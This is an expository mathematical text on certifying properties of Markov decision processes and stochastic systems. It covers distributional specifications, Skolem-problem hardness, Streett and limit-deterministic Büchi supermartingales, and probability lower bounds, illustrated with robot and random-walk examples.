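Akshay and colleagues return to the three-state MDP with a policy that always moves from A to B. The mass starts with one third in each state, and the specification is GF(mass at B ≥ 0.249). If A, B and C also stand for the masses at the three states, one step is

A′ = C/2, B′ = A, C′ = B + C/2.

| Step | A | B | C | B as a decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
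| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 7/24 | 1/4 | 11/24 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 11/48 | 7/24 | 23/48 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 23/96 | 11/48 | 17/32 | 0.229 |
| 6 | 17/64 | 23/96 | 95/192 | 0.240 |

The distributions converge to (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the only one that the step leaves unchanged. B swings above and below 1/4 on the way.

An automaton with two states suffices for the specification. It waits in q0, moves to the accepting state q1 when it reads a distribution with B ≥ 0.249, and returns to q0 at the next step. Since C already names a state in this example, let R be the ranking function. The prototype tool of Akshay and colleagues found

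R = 1 + 250A + 750C in q0, and R = 1.25 − 1.25C in q1.

While the automaton waits, R changes from 1 + 250A + 750C to 1 + 250(C/2) + 750(B + C/2). It falls by 250A + 250C − 750B, which equals 250 − 1000B because the masses sum to 1. This decrease exceeds 1 exactly when B < 0.249, which is when the automaton has to keep waiting.

The coefficients weight the probability mass by 250 in A, 0 in B and 750 in C. Per unit of mass, moving from A to B lowers the total by 250, a step from C lowers it by 250 on average, and moving from B to C raises it by 750. The total therefore falls as long as less than a quarter of the mass is at B.

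When the automaton moves to q1, the new value of R is 1.25A + 0.625C in terms of the old masses. This is at most 250A + 750C, so R falls by at least 1 here too. From q1, R may rise by any amount. In the run from the table, R starts at 334.3, drops to 0.6 in q1 and rises to 501 at step 2. It then falls to 417.7 at step 3, where B is large enough for the automaton to accept again.

These calculations hold for every distribution, so the certificate proves the specification from any initial distribution. The tool also returned an invariant, but every distribution satisfies its inequalities.

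R never exceeds 751, so the next acceptance comes within 751 steps, though the true wait for a distribution with B ≥ 0.249 is at most two steps. If A and B are both below 1/4, then C is above 1/2, so A is above 1/4 after one step and B is above 1/4 after two. A function that is 0 if B ≥ 1/4, 1 if only A ≥ 1/4, and 2 if both are below 1/4 therefore proves the stronger specification GF(B ≥ 1/4). This function has jumps. An affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the masses plus a constant, can't prove this specification with the same automaton, because near the limit it changes by less and less per step and can't keep falling by 1 while B is just under 1/4. The margin of 0.001 in the original threshold makes the affine certificate possible and is also why its coefficients are so large.

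The same chain illustrates a specification without a deterministic Büchi automaton, FG(B ≥ 0.249). At each step, B − 1/4 is minus the average of its two previous values, so once two consecutive values are within 0.001 of 0, all later ones are. This happens at steps 13 and 14. The guessing automaton for FG can wait until it reads the distribution at step 13 and then jump. A valid certificate assigns 14 − n to the waiting state paired with μₙ, for n up to 13, and 0 to the accepting state paired with any later distribution. I contains only these pairs. The right moment to jump is known from the start here, whereas no rule for jumping worked for the earlier chain with probabilities 1/k², because its labels were random.

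Invariants are important when the specification includes safety. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues ask whether C stays at 1/4 or more from the same start and under the same policy. It does, but the condition C ≥ 1/4 is not inductive, because the distribution (3/4, 0, 1/4) satisfies it and the next distribution has C = 1/8. Adding the condition A ≤ C makes the invariant inductive. The new A is C/2 and the new C is B + C/2, so A ≤ C still holds after the step. A ≤ C also implies A ≤ 1/2, so the new C, which equals 1/2 − A/2 + B/2, is at least 1/4.

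### One agent or a swarm

A statement about masses can be true when the corresponding statement about runs is false, and vice versa. Suppose a and b are absorbing states and each holds half the mass. Then GF(mass at a ≥ 0.5) holds, but half the runs never visit a. Now suppose the agent switches between a and b at every step, again starting with half the mass in each. Every run visits a infinitely often, but GF(mass at a ≥ 0.9) fails because the mass at a is always 0.5.

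The readings are linked in one way. If the mass at a is at least p infinitely often, then a run visits a infinitely often with probability at least p. This holds because, for every n, the run visits a at some step after n with probability at least p, and these events shrink to the event of infinitely many visits as n grows. In the example with absorbing states, this bound equals the true probability, 1/2. For visits to B in the three-state chain, the bound is only 0.249, although the true probability is 1.

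For a single agent, the reading about runs is usually the right one. An operator with one warehouse robot wants it to keep returning to its dock, so a specification that can hold even if the robot has a 50% chance of never returning is of little use. Bounds on the mass in unwanted states can mislead in the same way. "The mass in the narrow passage is always at most 0.1" permits every run to enter the passage, as long as they do so at different times. The two readings agree if the unwanted state is absorbing, like the stairs, because its mass at step n is then the probability that the robot has fallen by step n.

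The operator of a robot swarm may want such a bound. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* gives an example in which at least 90% of the robots must reach a target, while fewer than 10% may be stuck in an obstacle at any step. Tracking ten robots individually on an 8 × 8 grid takes 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, joint states, whereas a distribution over the grid is 64 numbers.

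The distribution gives the expected share of the swarm in each state, and a finite swarm fluctuates around it. With 1,000 independent robots and a mass of 1/4 at B, the standard deviation of the actual share is about 0.014, much more than the margin of 0.001 in the example. Over infinite time, the fluctuations can even reverse the answer. If finitely many independent robots follow the three-state chain, they will almost surely all be in B at once infinitely often, even though the mass at B converges to 1/4. A distributional proof is therefore most informative for very large populations, such as molecules, or for questions about the probabilities themselves. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a question, which is whether, given today's weather, there will be a day with less than a 50% chance of rain.

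### Why a complete rule is not a complete algorithm

On a finite Markov chain, the probability that a run reaches a given state takes polynomial time to compute. The distributional counterpart can be far harder, even without a policy to choose. In the three-state chain, consider the question of whether the mass at B is ever exactly 1/4. At step n it is

1/4 + wₙ/(12 · 2ⁿ), with w₀ = 1, w₁ = 2 and wₙ₊₂ = −wₙ₊₁ − 2wₙ.

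The sequence w begins 1, 2, −4, 0, 8, −8, −8, 24. Since w₃ = 0, B equals 1/4 at step 3. B never equals 1/4 again, because dividing the terms from w₄ on by 8 gives 1, −1, −1, 3 and so on, and the recurrence keeps all these quotients odd, so none of them is zero.

A sequence whose terms are fixed linear combinations of the k preceding terms, like w with k = 2, is a linear recurrence sequence of order k. The Skolem problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given such sequence contains a zero. Computing the terms one by one finds a zero if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends, and nobody has a general bound on how far it needs to go. The parity argument that settled w does not work for all sequences. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), algorithms exist up to order 4 and the problem is open from order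 5. It was still open after almost 90 years of work when *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) appeared in November 2026. For sequences whose characteristic roots are all distinct, *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) cites algorithms that depend on unproved conjectures in number theory.

Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Reachability problems for Markov chains*, reduced the Skolem problem to the question of whether the mass at a target state is ever exactly r. Vahanwala (2023), in *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains*, found a shorter reduction, which turns a sequence u of order k into a chain with only k + 1 states. The chain's transition matrix is a sum S + D. The matrix S sends every state to the same uniform distribution, and D is a small disturbance with SD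 = DS = 0. All the mixed products therefore vanish, and n steps of the chain give S + Dⁿ. Vahanwala chooses D so that the mass at the target after n steps is

1/(k + 1) + η · uₙ/ρⁿ,

where η and ρ are positive constants. The mass equals 1/(k + 1) exactly when uₙ = 0. An algorithm for distributional reachability would therefore solve the Skolem problem. Distributional safety, such as "the mass at s never exceeds r", is as hard as the related positivity problem, which asks whether all terms of a sequence are non-negative.

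This is consistent with the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the specification holds. The theorem's proof defines C by counting the steps to the next accepting state, which assumes that the specification holds. A procedure that always determined whether a certificate exists would again solve the Skolem problem. Akshay and colleagues therefore search only for affine certificates, with invariants that are conjunctions of affine inequalities.

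The search can fail to prove a specification that is true. The parity argument proves that the mass at B in the three-state chain is never exactly 1/4 from step 4 on. But a set defined by a conjunction of affine inequalities is convex. If it contains one distribution with B above 1/4 and another with B below, it also contains one with B equal to 1/4, so no such set can be the invariant.

Hard cases of this kind depend on exact thresholds. If the distributions converge to a limit where none of the specification's inequalities holds with equality, the labels stop changing after finitely many steps, and computing those steps is enough to check any omega-regular specification. With the threshold 0.249, the three-state chain reaches that point at step 13. *Decidability of Approximate Skolem Problem and Applications to Logical Verification* (Biscaia, Henriques and Mateus, 2014) proves that a version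 of the problem with an error tolerance is decidable. For exact thresholds, Aghamov and colleagues give an algorithm that works when the chain's transition matrix has at most three non-zero eigenvalues of absolute value below 1, counted with multiplicity. This covers every chain with up to four states, because 1 is always an eigenvalue.

For a fixed policy and one known starting distribution, direct computation may be simpler than a certificate. A certificate is better when the specification must hold from a set of initial distributions, since no finite number of simulations covers them all, or when the policy has yet to be found.

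## Ranking in expectation for proofs with probability one

When the corridor robot's wheels spin in cell n, it stays in cell n, so a Büchi ranking function would have to satisfy C(n) − 1 ≥ C(n), which is impossible. To prove that a single robot returns to the dock with probability one, it is enough to show that the rank decreases on average over the possible next states.

Let W(n) = n be the distance to the dock. In cells 1 to 3, the expected next value of W is

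(2/3)(n − 1) + (1/3)n = n − 2/3.

This average fall of 2/3 is enough to prove that the robot almost surely returns to the dock infinitely often.

A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers in which the expected next number, given everything that has happened so far, is at most the current one. The usual example is a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favour the gambler. The robot's distance is a supermartingale until the robot reaches the dock. The distance then jumps back to 3, so the proof needs a rule for where such jumps are harmless.

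### The conditions

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy gave such a rule for Streett pairs, and therefore for every omega-regular property. A run satisfies the pair (A, B) if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. Let s′ be the random state that follows s under the fixed policy. A Streett supermartingale for (A, B) consists of a set I of states, a function W on I and a constant ε > 0 such that:

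- The initial state lies in I, and from every state in I the next state also lies in I with probability one.
- W(s) ≥ 0 for every s in I.
- E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) − ε for every s in I that is in A but not in B.
- E[W(s′)] ≤ W(s) for every s in I that is in neither A nor B.

W only has to be non-negative on B, where it may rise by any amount. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate et al., states the rule this way. The original 2024 version also capped the expected rise on B at a constant M.

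The expectation averages over both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response, so the policy can keep sampling its actions. The all-runs rule would instead require treating every action the policy might sample as a possible move of an adversary.

Both of the robot's Streett pairs can use the invariant I = {0, 1, 2, 3}. For GF dock, the certificate is W(n) = n with ε = 2/3, and W rises only at the dock, which is in B. For G not-stairs, A contains only the stairs, which lie outside I, so the invariant is enough to prove the property and W can be 0 everywhere.

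The size of the probabilities matters here, unlike in a proof about all runs. In the endless corridor, where the robot moves towards the dock with probability p and away from it otherwise, W(n) = n falls by an average of 2p − 1 per step. For p = 0.6 the average fall is 0.2, which proves GF dock. For p = 1/2 it is zero, and no other function works either, although the robot still returns to the dock with probability one.

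### Why the function may jump at B

A run violates the pair exactly when it eventually stops visiting B but keeps visiting A. A certificate therefore has to limit how many times a run can visit A before its next visit to B. When the run reaches B, the count restarts from the current value of W.

That value must be finite, but its average can be infinite. Suppose every move in the endless corridor succeeds, and the job at the dock takes the robot to cell 2 with probability 1/2, cell 4 with probability 1/4, cell 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Kura and Unno use this chain as an example. The expected distance of a job is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. But each job's distance is finite, and W(n) = n falls by 1 per step until the robot is back at the dock, so W is a valid certificate.

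The bound M in the original rule excludes this certificate and every certificate for Kura and Unno's non-random program of ever longer countdowns. If the countdowns have lengths 1, 2, 3, ..., then after k of them W has risen by at most kM at the restarts and fallen by at least εk(k + 1)/2 in between. For large k the falls exceed the rises by more than W's initial value, so W would be negative. Kura and Unno therefore dropped the bound.

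### Soundness

Take any state s in I outside B, start the system there and stop it at its first visit to B, if it makes one. Before the stop, the expected value of W never rises, and every visit to A lowers it by at least ε. Adding up the first t steps gives

E[W after t steps or at the stop] + ε · E[visits to A in those steps] ≤ W(s).

W is non-negative, so the expected number of visits to A is at most W(s)/ε. This bound doesn't depend on t, so it also holds for all the visits to A before the first visit to B. A random number with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, so with probability one the system starting from s visits A only finitely often before it next visits B, or in total if it never visits B.

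A run that violates the pair visits A infinitely often but B only finitely often, so there is a step t from which it never visits B but visits A infinitely often. For each fixed t, this has probability zero by the previous argument applied to the state at step t. There are countably many values of t, and a countable union of events with probability zero has probability zero, so the pair holds almost surely.

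The proof fixes t in advance. Starting the count at the last visit to B would be shorter, but the expectations in the rule would no longer apply. Whether a visit is the last one depends on the future, and knowing something about the future changes the probabilities of the next steps.

The robot's expected number of steps from cell 3 to the dock is at most 3 ÷ (2/3) = 4.5. This bound is exact here because each of the three cells takes 1.5 steps on average. With the step that leaves the dock, a full round takes 5.5 steps on average, which agrees with the long-run probability of 2/11 of finding the robot at the dock.

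A Büchi ranking function would have limited the length of every trip, but a Streett supermartingale limits only the average length. Still, by Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable with mean 4.5 is at least 45 with probability at most 1/10, so at least 90% of the trips take fewer than 45 steps.

### Why the function must not be negative

A fall in expectation can come from very large but very rare drops. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (Takisaka, Qing and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a short program. It starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and runs as long as x ≥ 0. Each round adds 1 to y and then, with probability 2⁻ʸ, sets x to −2ʸ, which ends the program.

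Each round lowers x by 2⁻ʸ · 2ʸ = 1 on average, and x is non-negative while the program runs. But the program ends with probability at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. So x is not a valid certificate, because a valid certificate would imply that the program almost surely ends.

Here B is the set of states where the program has ended, and x is negative only there. The soundness proof fails because it includes the value of W when the program ends, which can be a very large negative number in this program. W therefore has to be non-negative on B, even though the rule does not limit how much W can rise there.

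This restriction can rule out a formula as simple as x, even when it satisfies every other condition. Takisaka and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough for polynomial functions if the program draws its random values from a fixed, finite list of suitable distributions, which can include any distribution with a bounded range. Their result does not cover the program above because its branching probability changes from round to round.

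### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy derive soundness from a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Let Vₜ, Uₜ and Rₜ be non-negative random numbers whose values are known at step t, and suppose that at every step

E[Vₜ₊₁ | everything up to step t] ≤ Vₜ − Uₜ + Rₜ.

Then, with probability one, the sum of all the Uₜ is finite or the sum of all the Rₜ is infinite. According to *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Robbins and Siegmund called such a sequence V an almost supermartingale. Without the Rₜ, V would be an ordinary supermartingale. Reinforcement learning researchers use the theorem to prove that learning algorithms converge.

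To apply it to the 2024 rule, let Vₜ be the value of W at step t. Let Uₜ be ε if the state is in A but not B, and 0 otherwise. Let Rₜ be M if the state is in B, and 0 otherwise. The sum of the Uₜ is finite exactly when the run visits A outside B finitely often, and the sum of the Rₜ is finite exactly when it visits B finitely often. So if the run visits B only finitely often, it almost surely visits A only finitely often, which is what the Streett pair requires.

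The theorem has a short proof. Adding all the earlier U's to Vₜ and subtracting all the earlier R's gives a supermartingale. If we stop this process as soon as the R's add up to more than a fixed number a, it stays above −a until then. A supermartingale with a fixed lower bound almost surely converges to a finite number. On a run whose R's sum to at most a, the process never stops, so the U's almost surely have a finite sum. Applying this argument to every whole number a covers all runs on which the R's have a finite sum.

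*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) quotes a related result from the same work, that V itself almost surely converges on the runs where the R's have a finite sum. For a certificate, W would then converge on any run that stopped visiting B, which it could not do while visits to A kept lowering it by ε on average.

The theorem doesn't need the constant M. If Rₜ is the actual expected rise at the current state of B, and each expected rise is finite, then finitely many visits to B still give a finite sum. Only cases such as the jobs with infinite expected distance need the direct proof.

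### Several pairs

A specification with k Streett pairs needs k functions, one for each pair, and they can share an invariant. Each function proves that its pair holds with probability one. Because there are finitely many pairs, they also all hold together with probability one, and so the whole specification does too.

One function usually can't work for several pairs, because it may jump only on the set B of its own pair. Suppose the robot has to visit both cell 0 and cell 3 infinitely often, and its policy drives it back and forth between them. For cell 0, W can be the number of successful moves left until the robot next arrives there. This number jumps at cell 0 but has to keep falling at cell 3. The function for cell 3 jumps at cell 3 and has to keep falling at cell 0.

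Splitting a single pair can also help, because two simple functions can then replace a complicated one. Takisaka and colleagues point out that (A, B) follows from the pairs (S, B) and (A without S, B together with S), where S is any set of states outside B. If a run visits B only finitely often, the first pair implies that it visits S only finitely often, and the second pair then implies the same for the rest of A.

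### Persistence and recurrence

Before the Streett rule there were separate rules for persistence, FG T, and recurrence, GF T, where T is a set of states. Chakarov (2016), in *Deductive Verification of Infinite-State Stochastic Systems using Martingales*, proves both sound. Each uses a non-negative function V that falls by at least some c > 0 in expectation outside T. They differ in what V may do inside T, and both are special cases of the Streett rule:

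| Property | V inside T | Streett pair |
|---|---|---|
| FG T | must not rise in expectation | A = outside T, B empty |
| GF T | may rise by at most a constant H in expectation | A = outside T, B = T |

One of Chakarov's examples of persistence is a number x between 0 and 1 that changes at each step to x² or to 2x − x², with probability 1/2 each. The function V(x) = x(1 − x) works as a certificate because it falls by exactly V² per step on average, whereas x stays the same on average. While x is between 0.05 and 0.95, V is above 0.0475, so its average fall is more than 0.0022 per step. Elsewhere V doesn't rise on average. So x almost surely ends up within 0.05 of 0 or of 1 and stays there, though the certificate doesn't show which end.

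The condition inside T is easy to violate when noise acts on the system at every step. Chakarov proposes (x₁ − 18.3)² + (x₂ − 18.8)² as a persistence certificate for two heated rooms with temperatures x₁ and x₂. This function is 0 when x₁ = 18.3 and x₂ = 18.8, but the noise makes it positive at the next step. Its expected value therefore rises, which violates the persistence rule. If the noise is bounded, a function that is 0 on a whole region the temperatures cannot leave would avoid the problem. Squared distances are better suited to the recurrence rule, which permits a rise inside T.

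### When neither part holds on its own

Some specifications combine persistence and recurrence with "or". For example, "if jobs arrive infinitely often, the robot completes jobs infinitely often" means that jobs arrive only finitely often or the robot completes them infinitely often. One run may satisfy the first condition and another run the second.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy give a system where this happens. A whole number x starts at 0 and moves to 1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. After that, a positive x grows by 1 at each step, and a negative x falls by 2. The specification is GF(x is even) or FG(x < 0). It always holds, because positive runs reach even numbers infinitely often and negative runs stay negative. But negative runs also stay odd after the first step, so each part of the specification holds with probability only 1/2, and no sound rule can prove that either part holds almost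 surely.

The specification can be written as a Streett pair (A, B), where A is the set where x ≥ 0 and B is the set of even numbers. The certificate is W = 1 for odd x and W = 0 for even x. From a positive odd number, x moves to an even one, so W falls by 1. From a negative odd number, x moves to another odd number, so W stays at 1, which is allowed because negative odd numbers are in neither A nor B. W rises only from even numbers, where an increase is allowed. The proof does not require determining which part of the specification a run will satisfy.

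### A noisy linear system

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also work through a system with continuous states, where the automaton is part of the proof. A quantity x starts at 100 and changes by

x′ = 0.5x + w,

where w is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, independently at each step. The factor 0.5 is the policy's only parameter. The specification is (x ≥ −1) U G(−1 ≤ x ≤ 1). It requires x to settle between −1 and 1 eventually and never to drop below −1 before that.

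The automaton has three states. It moves to q0 when it reads a value above 1, and to q1 when it reads a value between −1 and 1. If it ever reads a value below −1, it moves to q2 and stays there. It starts in q0. A run satisfies the specification if the automaton is in q0 and q2 only finitely often, so there is one Streett pair, with A = {q0, q2} and B empty. W may therefore never rise in expectation, and it must fall in q0. In q2 it would have to fall forever, so the invariant has to exclude q2 altogether. The invariant and certificate are:

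| Automaton state | Values of x in I | W |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | x ≥ −0.2 | x + 1 |
| q1 | −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 | 0 |
| q2 | none | not needed |

We can check the invariant by considering each possible move. If the automaton is in q0 and x > 1, it stays in q0, and the next x is above 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it is in q0 and x is between −0.2 and 1, it moves to q1, and the next x is between −0.2 and 0.6. If it is in q1, x is at most 0.9, so it stays in q1, and the next x is between −0.2 and 0.55. All these states are in I, and x never gets near −1, so the automaton never moves to q2.

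The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the expectations. In q0 with x > 1, the expected next value of W is 0.5x + 1, so W falls in expectation by 0.5x, which is more than 0.5. In q0 with x between −0.2 and 1, W falls from x + 1, which is at least 0.8, to 0. In q1, W stays at 0. W is non-negative on I, so all the conditions hold with ε = 0.5.

The limit of 0.9 in q1 matters because the automaton would return to q0 if x rose above 1 again, and W would then jump from 0 to more than 1. W can also be 0 throughout q1 because it depends on the automaton state, which gives it a flat region that the squared distance for the rooms lacks.

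W is 101 at the start, so the expected number of steps in q0 is at most 101/0.5 = 202. The actual number is always 8, because x roughly halves at each step and is below 1 from step 7 on. The noise is so small that this policy satisfies the specification on every run, not just almost surely.

This depends on the noise being bounded. If w were normally distributed with the same variance, x would eventually fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and −1 would be 15 standard deviations away. x would take something like 10⁵⁰ steps to fall that far, but over infinite time it almost surely would, so the specification would hold with probability zero.

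## Lower bounds on the probability of satisfaction

Suppose the corridor robot starts on a ramp. Its first step takes it into cell 3 with probability 0.95 and onto the stairs with probability 0.05. From cell 3 it behaves as before, so it satisfies its specification with probability 0.95. We can prove nothing about this robot with the Streett rule, because every invariant that contains the ramp also contains the stairs, where the robot stays forever and never docks. A proof that the probability is at least p must allow the robot to leave the set I and bound the probability that it does.

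### The chance of ever leaving a set

A safety supermartingale for a set I is a function V₀ on the states such that:

- V₀(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- E[V₀(s′)] ≤ V₀(s) for every s in I.
- V₀(s) ≥ 1 for every s outside I.

The probability that a system starting in s₀ ever leaves I is then at most V₀(s₀). If the starting state is random, the bound is the average of V₀ over the starting states. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces this rule to a 1965 paper by Kushner.

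The rule follows from the maximal inequality: a non-negative supermartingale starting at v has probability at most v/a of ever reaching a level a > 0. For example, a gambler who has 1 dollar, cannot borrow and plays games that don't favour him has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever owning 10 dollars. We can prove the inequality by stopping the sequence when it first reaches a. Its expected value after t steps is still at most v. Sequences that have reached a by then contribute at least a times their probability, and the others contribute at least zero. The probability of reaching a within t steps is therefore at most v/a. Since this bound is the same for every t, it also holds over infinite time.

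V₀ does not rise in expectation before the system first leaves I, so V₀ stopped at that time is a non-negative supermartingale. Since V₀ is at least 1 when the system leaves I, the probability of leaving is at most the probability that this supermartingale reaches 1, which is at most V₀(s₀).

For the robot on the ramp, let I contain the ramp and cells 0 to 3. Let V₀ be 0.05 on the ramp, 1 on the stairs and 0 in cells 0 to 3. On the ramp, the expected next value is 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.05, so V₀ does not rise in expectation. In cells 0 to 3, V₀ stays at 0. The robot therefore leaves I with probability at most 0.05.

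A set with such a bound is a stochastic invariant, a notion from *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016), which concerns programs that terminate with probability less than one.

### Adding the Streett conditions

A stochastic invariant handles only safety. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy combine it with one Streett supermartingale for each pair (A, B) of a deterministic Streett automaton. Each supermartingale must satisfy the usual conditions on I and be non-negative everywhere. The system then satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀).

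The earlier soundness proof needs only a small change, which is to stop the system at its first exit from I as well as at its first visit to B. The proof then shows that the probability of a run staying in I and violating the specification is zero. W must be non-negative outside I because the calculation uses its value at the exit.

For GF dock, the robot's function is W(n) = n in cells 0 to 3, as before, with W = 4 on the ramp and W = 0 on the stairs. From the ramp, the expected next value of W is 0.95 · 3 = 2.85, so W falls by 1.15 on average. For G not-stairs, W can be 0 everywhere. The certificate gives a lower bound of 0.95, which is the true probability of satisfaction.

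A lower bound on the probability of satisfying the negated specification gives an upper bound for the original. Let the set now contain only the ramp and the stairs, and let V₀ be 0.95 on the ramp, 0 on the stairs and 1 elsewhere. A run that never leaves this set goes straight onto the stairs and violates the specification. The robot therefore violates the specification with probability at least 0.05 and satisfies it with probability at most 0.95.

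On an infinite chain the bound may be inexact. Abate and colleagues use a random walk on the whole numbers that goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, but stops for good at 0. From x, it reaches 0 with probability (49/51)ˣ, which is about 0.6703 for x = 10. To prove a lower bound for GF(x = 0), choose a limit y, let I = {0, …, y − 1}, and use

V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)ʸ) and W(x) = y − x.

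W falls by 0.02 per step on average until the walk reaches 0. Without the limit y, W would become negative as the walk drifted upwards. The limit lowers the bound, because the proof counts every walk that reaches y as a failure, even though it might still come back to 0. The bound is 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200. No finite y gives the exact value, but the gap can be made arbitrarily small. On a finite chain, some choice of I always gives the exact probability.

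The same method works for the specification (x ≥ 10) U G(x ≥ 100), which requires the walk to eventually stay at 100 or above forever without first falling below 10. Abate and colleagues prove that a walk starting at x = 50 satisfies it with probability between 0.80 and 0.81. Their Streett supermartingale is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which falls by only about 2 · 10⁻⁴⁴ per step at x = 100, but this is enough because ε only has to be positive.

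### Limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingales

Henzinger and colleagues start from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead. In their product, a random disturbance affects the system's next state, and the automaton may have several permitted moves. An automaton state is rejecting if no path leads from it to an accepting state.

A limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale consists of a safety function S, a liveness function L and an ordinary invariant I of the product. The invariant may contain rejecting states. For some constants η ≤ 0 and ε, M, ε′, M′ > 0, the certificate has to meet these conditions:

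- Every initial state lies in I and has S ≤ η.
- Every rejecting state in I has S ≥ 0.
- L ≥ 0 on I.
- From every non-rejecting state in I with S ≤ 0, the automaton has at least one permitted move for which all of the following hold:
  - The next product state lies in I, whatever the disturbance.
  - S falls by at least ε in expectation.
  - The change in S always lies in one fixed interval of length M, whatever the disturbance.
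  - L falls by at least ε′ in expectation if the current state is not accepting, and rises by at most M′ in expectation if it is.

The policy then satisfies the specification with probability at least

1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The bound improves as the starting value η becomes more negative, as S falls faster and as its changes become less spread out.

The last condition also determines when the automaton jumps, by requiring a single move to work for both S and L. Otherwise, with the automaton for FG a, one function could be justified by waiting, which is always safe, and the other by jumping, which is the only way to accept. Together they would prove nothing, since no single run of the automaton does both. Henzinger and colleagues turn the product into a Markov chain by putting the automaton's states in a fixed order and always taking the first suitable move.

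The proof has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part uses a known bound for functions such as S, and this bound follows from the maximal inequality. Let λ = 8ε/M². By Hoeffding's lemma, a random number X with mean m and a range of length M satisfies E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λm + λ²M²/8). If X is the change in S over one step, then m ≤ −ε, so the right-hand side is at most exp(−λε + λ²M²/8) = 1. The function exp(λS) therefore does not rise in expectation. It starts at exp(λη) or less and is at least 1 wherever S ≥ 0, so the product reaches a state with S ≥ 0 with probability at most exp(8ηε/M²).

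For the liveness part, we freeze the product as soon as S ≥ 0 and count the frozen states as accepting. L then satisfies Chakarov's rule for recurrence, so the product almost surely either visits accepting states infinitely often or reaches a state with S ≥ 0. Subtracting the probability of the second case from 1 gives the lower bound for the product. The bound also holds for the policy, because the probability that the policy satisfies the specification is at least the probability that the product accepts.

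Their example is the earlier walk with steps from −2 to 1, which starts between 2 and 3 and freezes above 100. The specification is GF(x ≤ 0). The automaton is in a waiting state after reading x > 0 and in an accepting state after reading x ≤ 0. Neither state is rejecting, but S is still necessary because L could not keep falling once the walk had frozen. S can be x − 100, which falls by 1/2 on average, changes within an interval of length 3 and starts at −97 or less. The probability of satisfaction is then at least 1 − exp(−8 · 97 · 0.5/9), which differs from 1 by about 2 · 10⁻¹⁹. L can be x + 3 in the waiting state and 0 in the accepting state. The walk is always above −2 in the waiting state, so L is positive there and falls by at least 1/2 on average. The prototype tool of Henzinger and colleagues found S = (5/16)x − 9 with η = −8, which gives a lower bound of 1 − e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.99995.

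### Comparing the two rules

The proof above turns every such S into a safety supermartingale exp(λS), but the reverse does not work. S has to keep falling on average while the run stays where S ≤ 0, even in accepting states. On a finite chain S has a smallest value, so it cannot fall forever, and the run would almost surely reach a state with S ≥ 0, which contradicts a positive bound. Therefore, no limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale can prove a positive probability for a finite chain, including the robot on the ramp.

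Adding a step counter to the robot's state makes the chain infinite and a proof possible. Let S be −1 on the ramp, 0.01 on the stairs and −2.11 on arrival in cell 3, and let it fall by 1 at every later step. On the ramp, the expected next value is 0.05 · 0.01 − 0.95 · 2.11 ≈ −2.004, so S falls by more than 1 on average. Its changes range from −1.11 to 1.01, an interval of length 2.12. The bound is 1 − exp(−8/2.12²), or about 0.83, compared with the exact 0.95 from V₀. The bound is loose because the exponential formula uses only the average fall and the range of the changes, not the probability of the one bad step.

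*Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of safety function experimentally and also obtained better bounds with the non-negative kind. But S can have a simpler formula, as in the frozen walk, where S is linear and the corresponding V₀ is exponential. This matters when a solver searches only for polynomials. For example, for the walk that stops at 0, Abate and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 0.621 with polynomials of degree 5, although the true value is 0.670.

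The choice of automaton also affects the bound that can be proved. For the earlier chain, whose label at step k is b with probability 1/k² and a otherwise, no certificate on the Büchi product can prove the full probability of FG a, because no rule for jumping achieves it. With a deterministic Streett automaton, let W be the sum of 1/j² over all steps j still to come, plus 1 if the last label was b. At step k the sum shrinks by 1/k², which exactly offsets the chance of a new b. In expectation, W therefore never rises, and it falls by 1 whenever the last label was b. This proves FG a with probability one. However, a Streett certificate needs V₀ and a function for every pair, whereas a Büchi certificate always needs just two functions.

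### Hazards that keep returning

Neither rule can give a useful bound if the system repeatedly risks leaving the safe set. If it leaves with probability at least δ > 0 at every step, it stays inside for n steps with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, prove a more general version that does not require this risk at every step. If, from every state in the set, the system stays inside for the next m steps with probability at most ρ < 1, then it stays inside for n steps with probability at most ρ^⌊n/m⌋.

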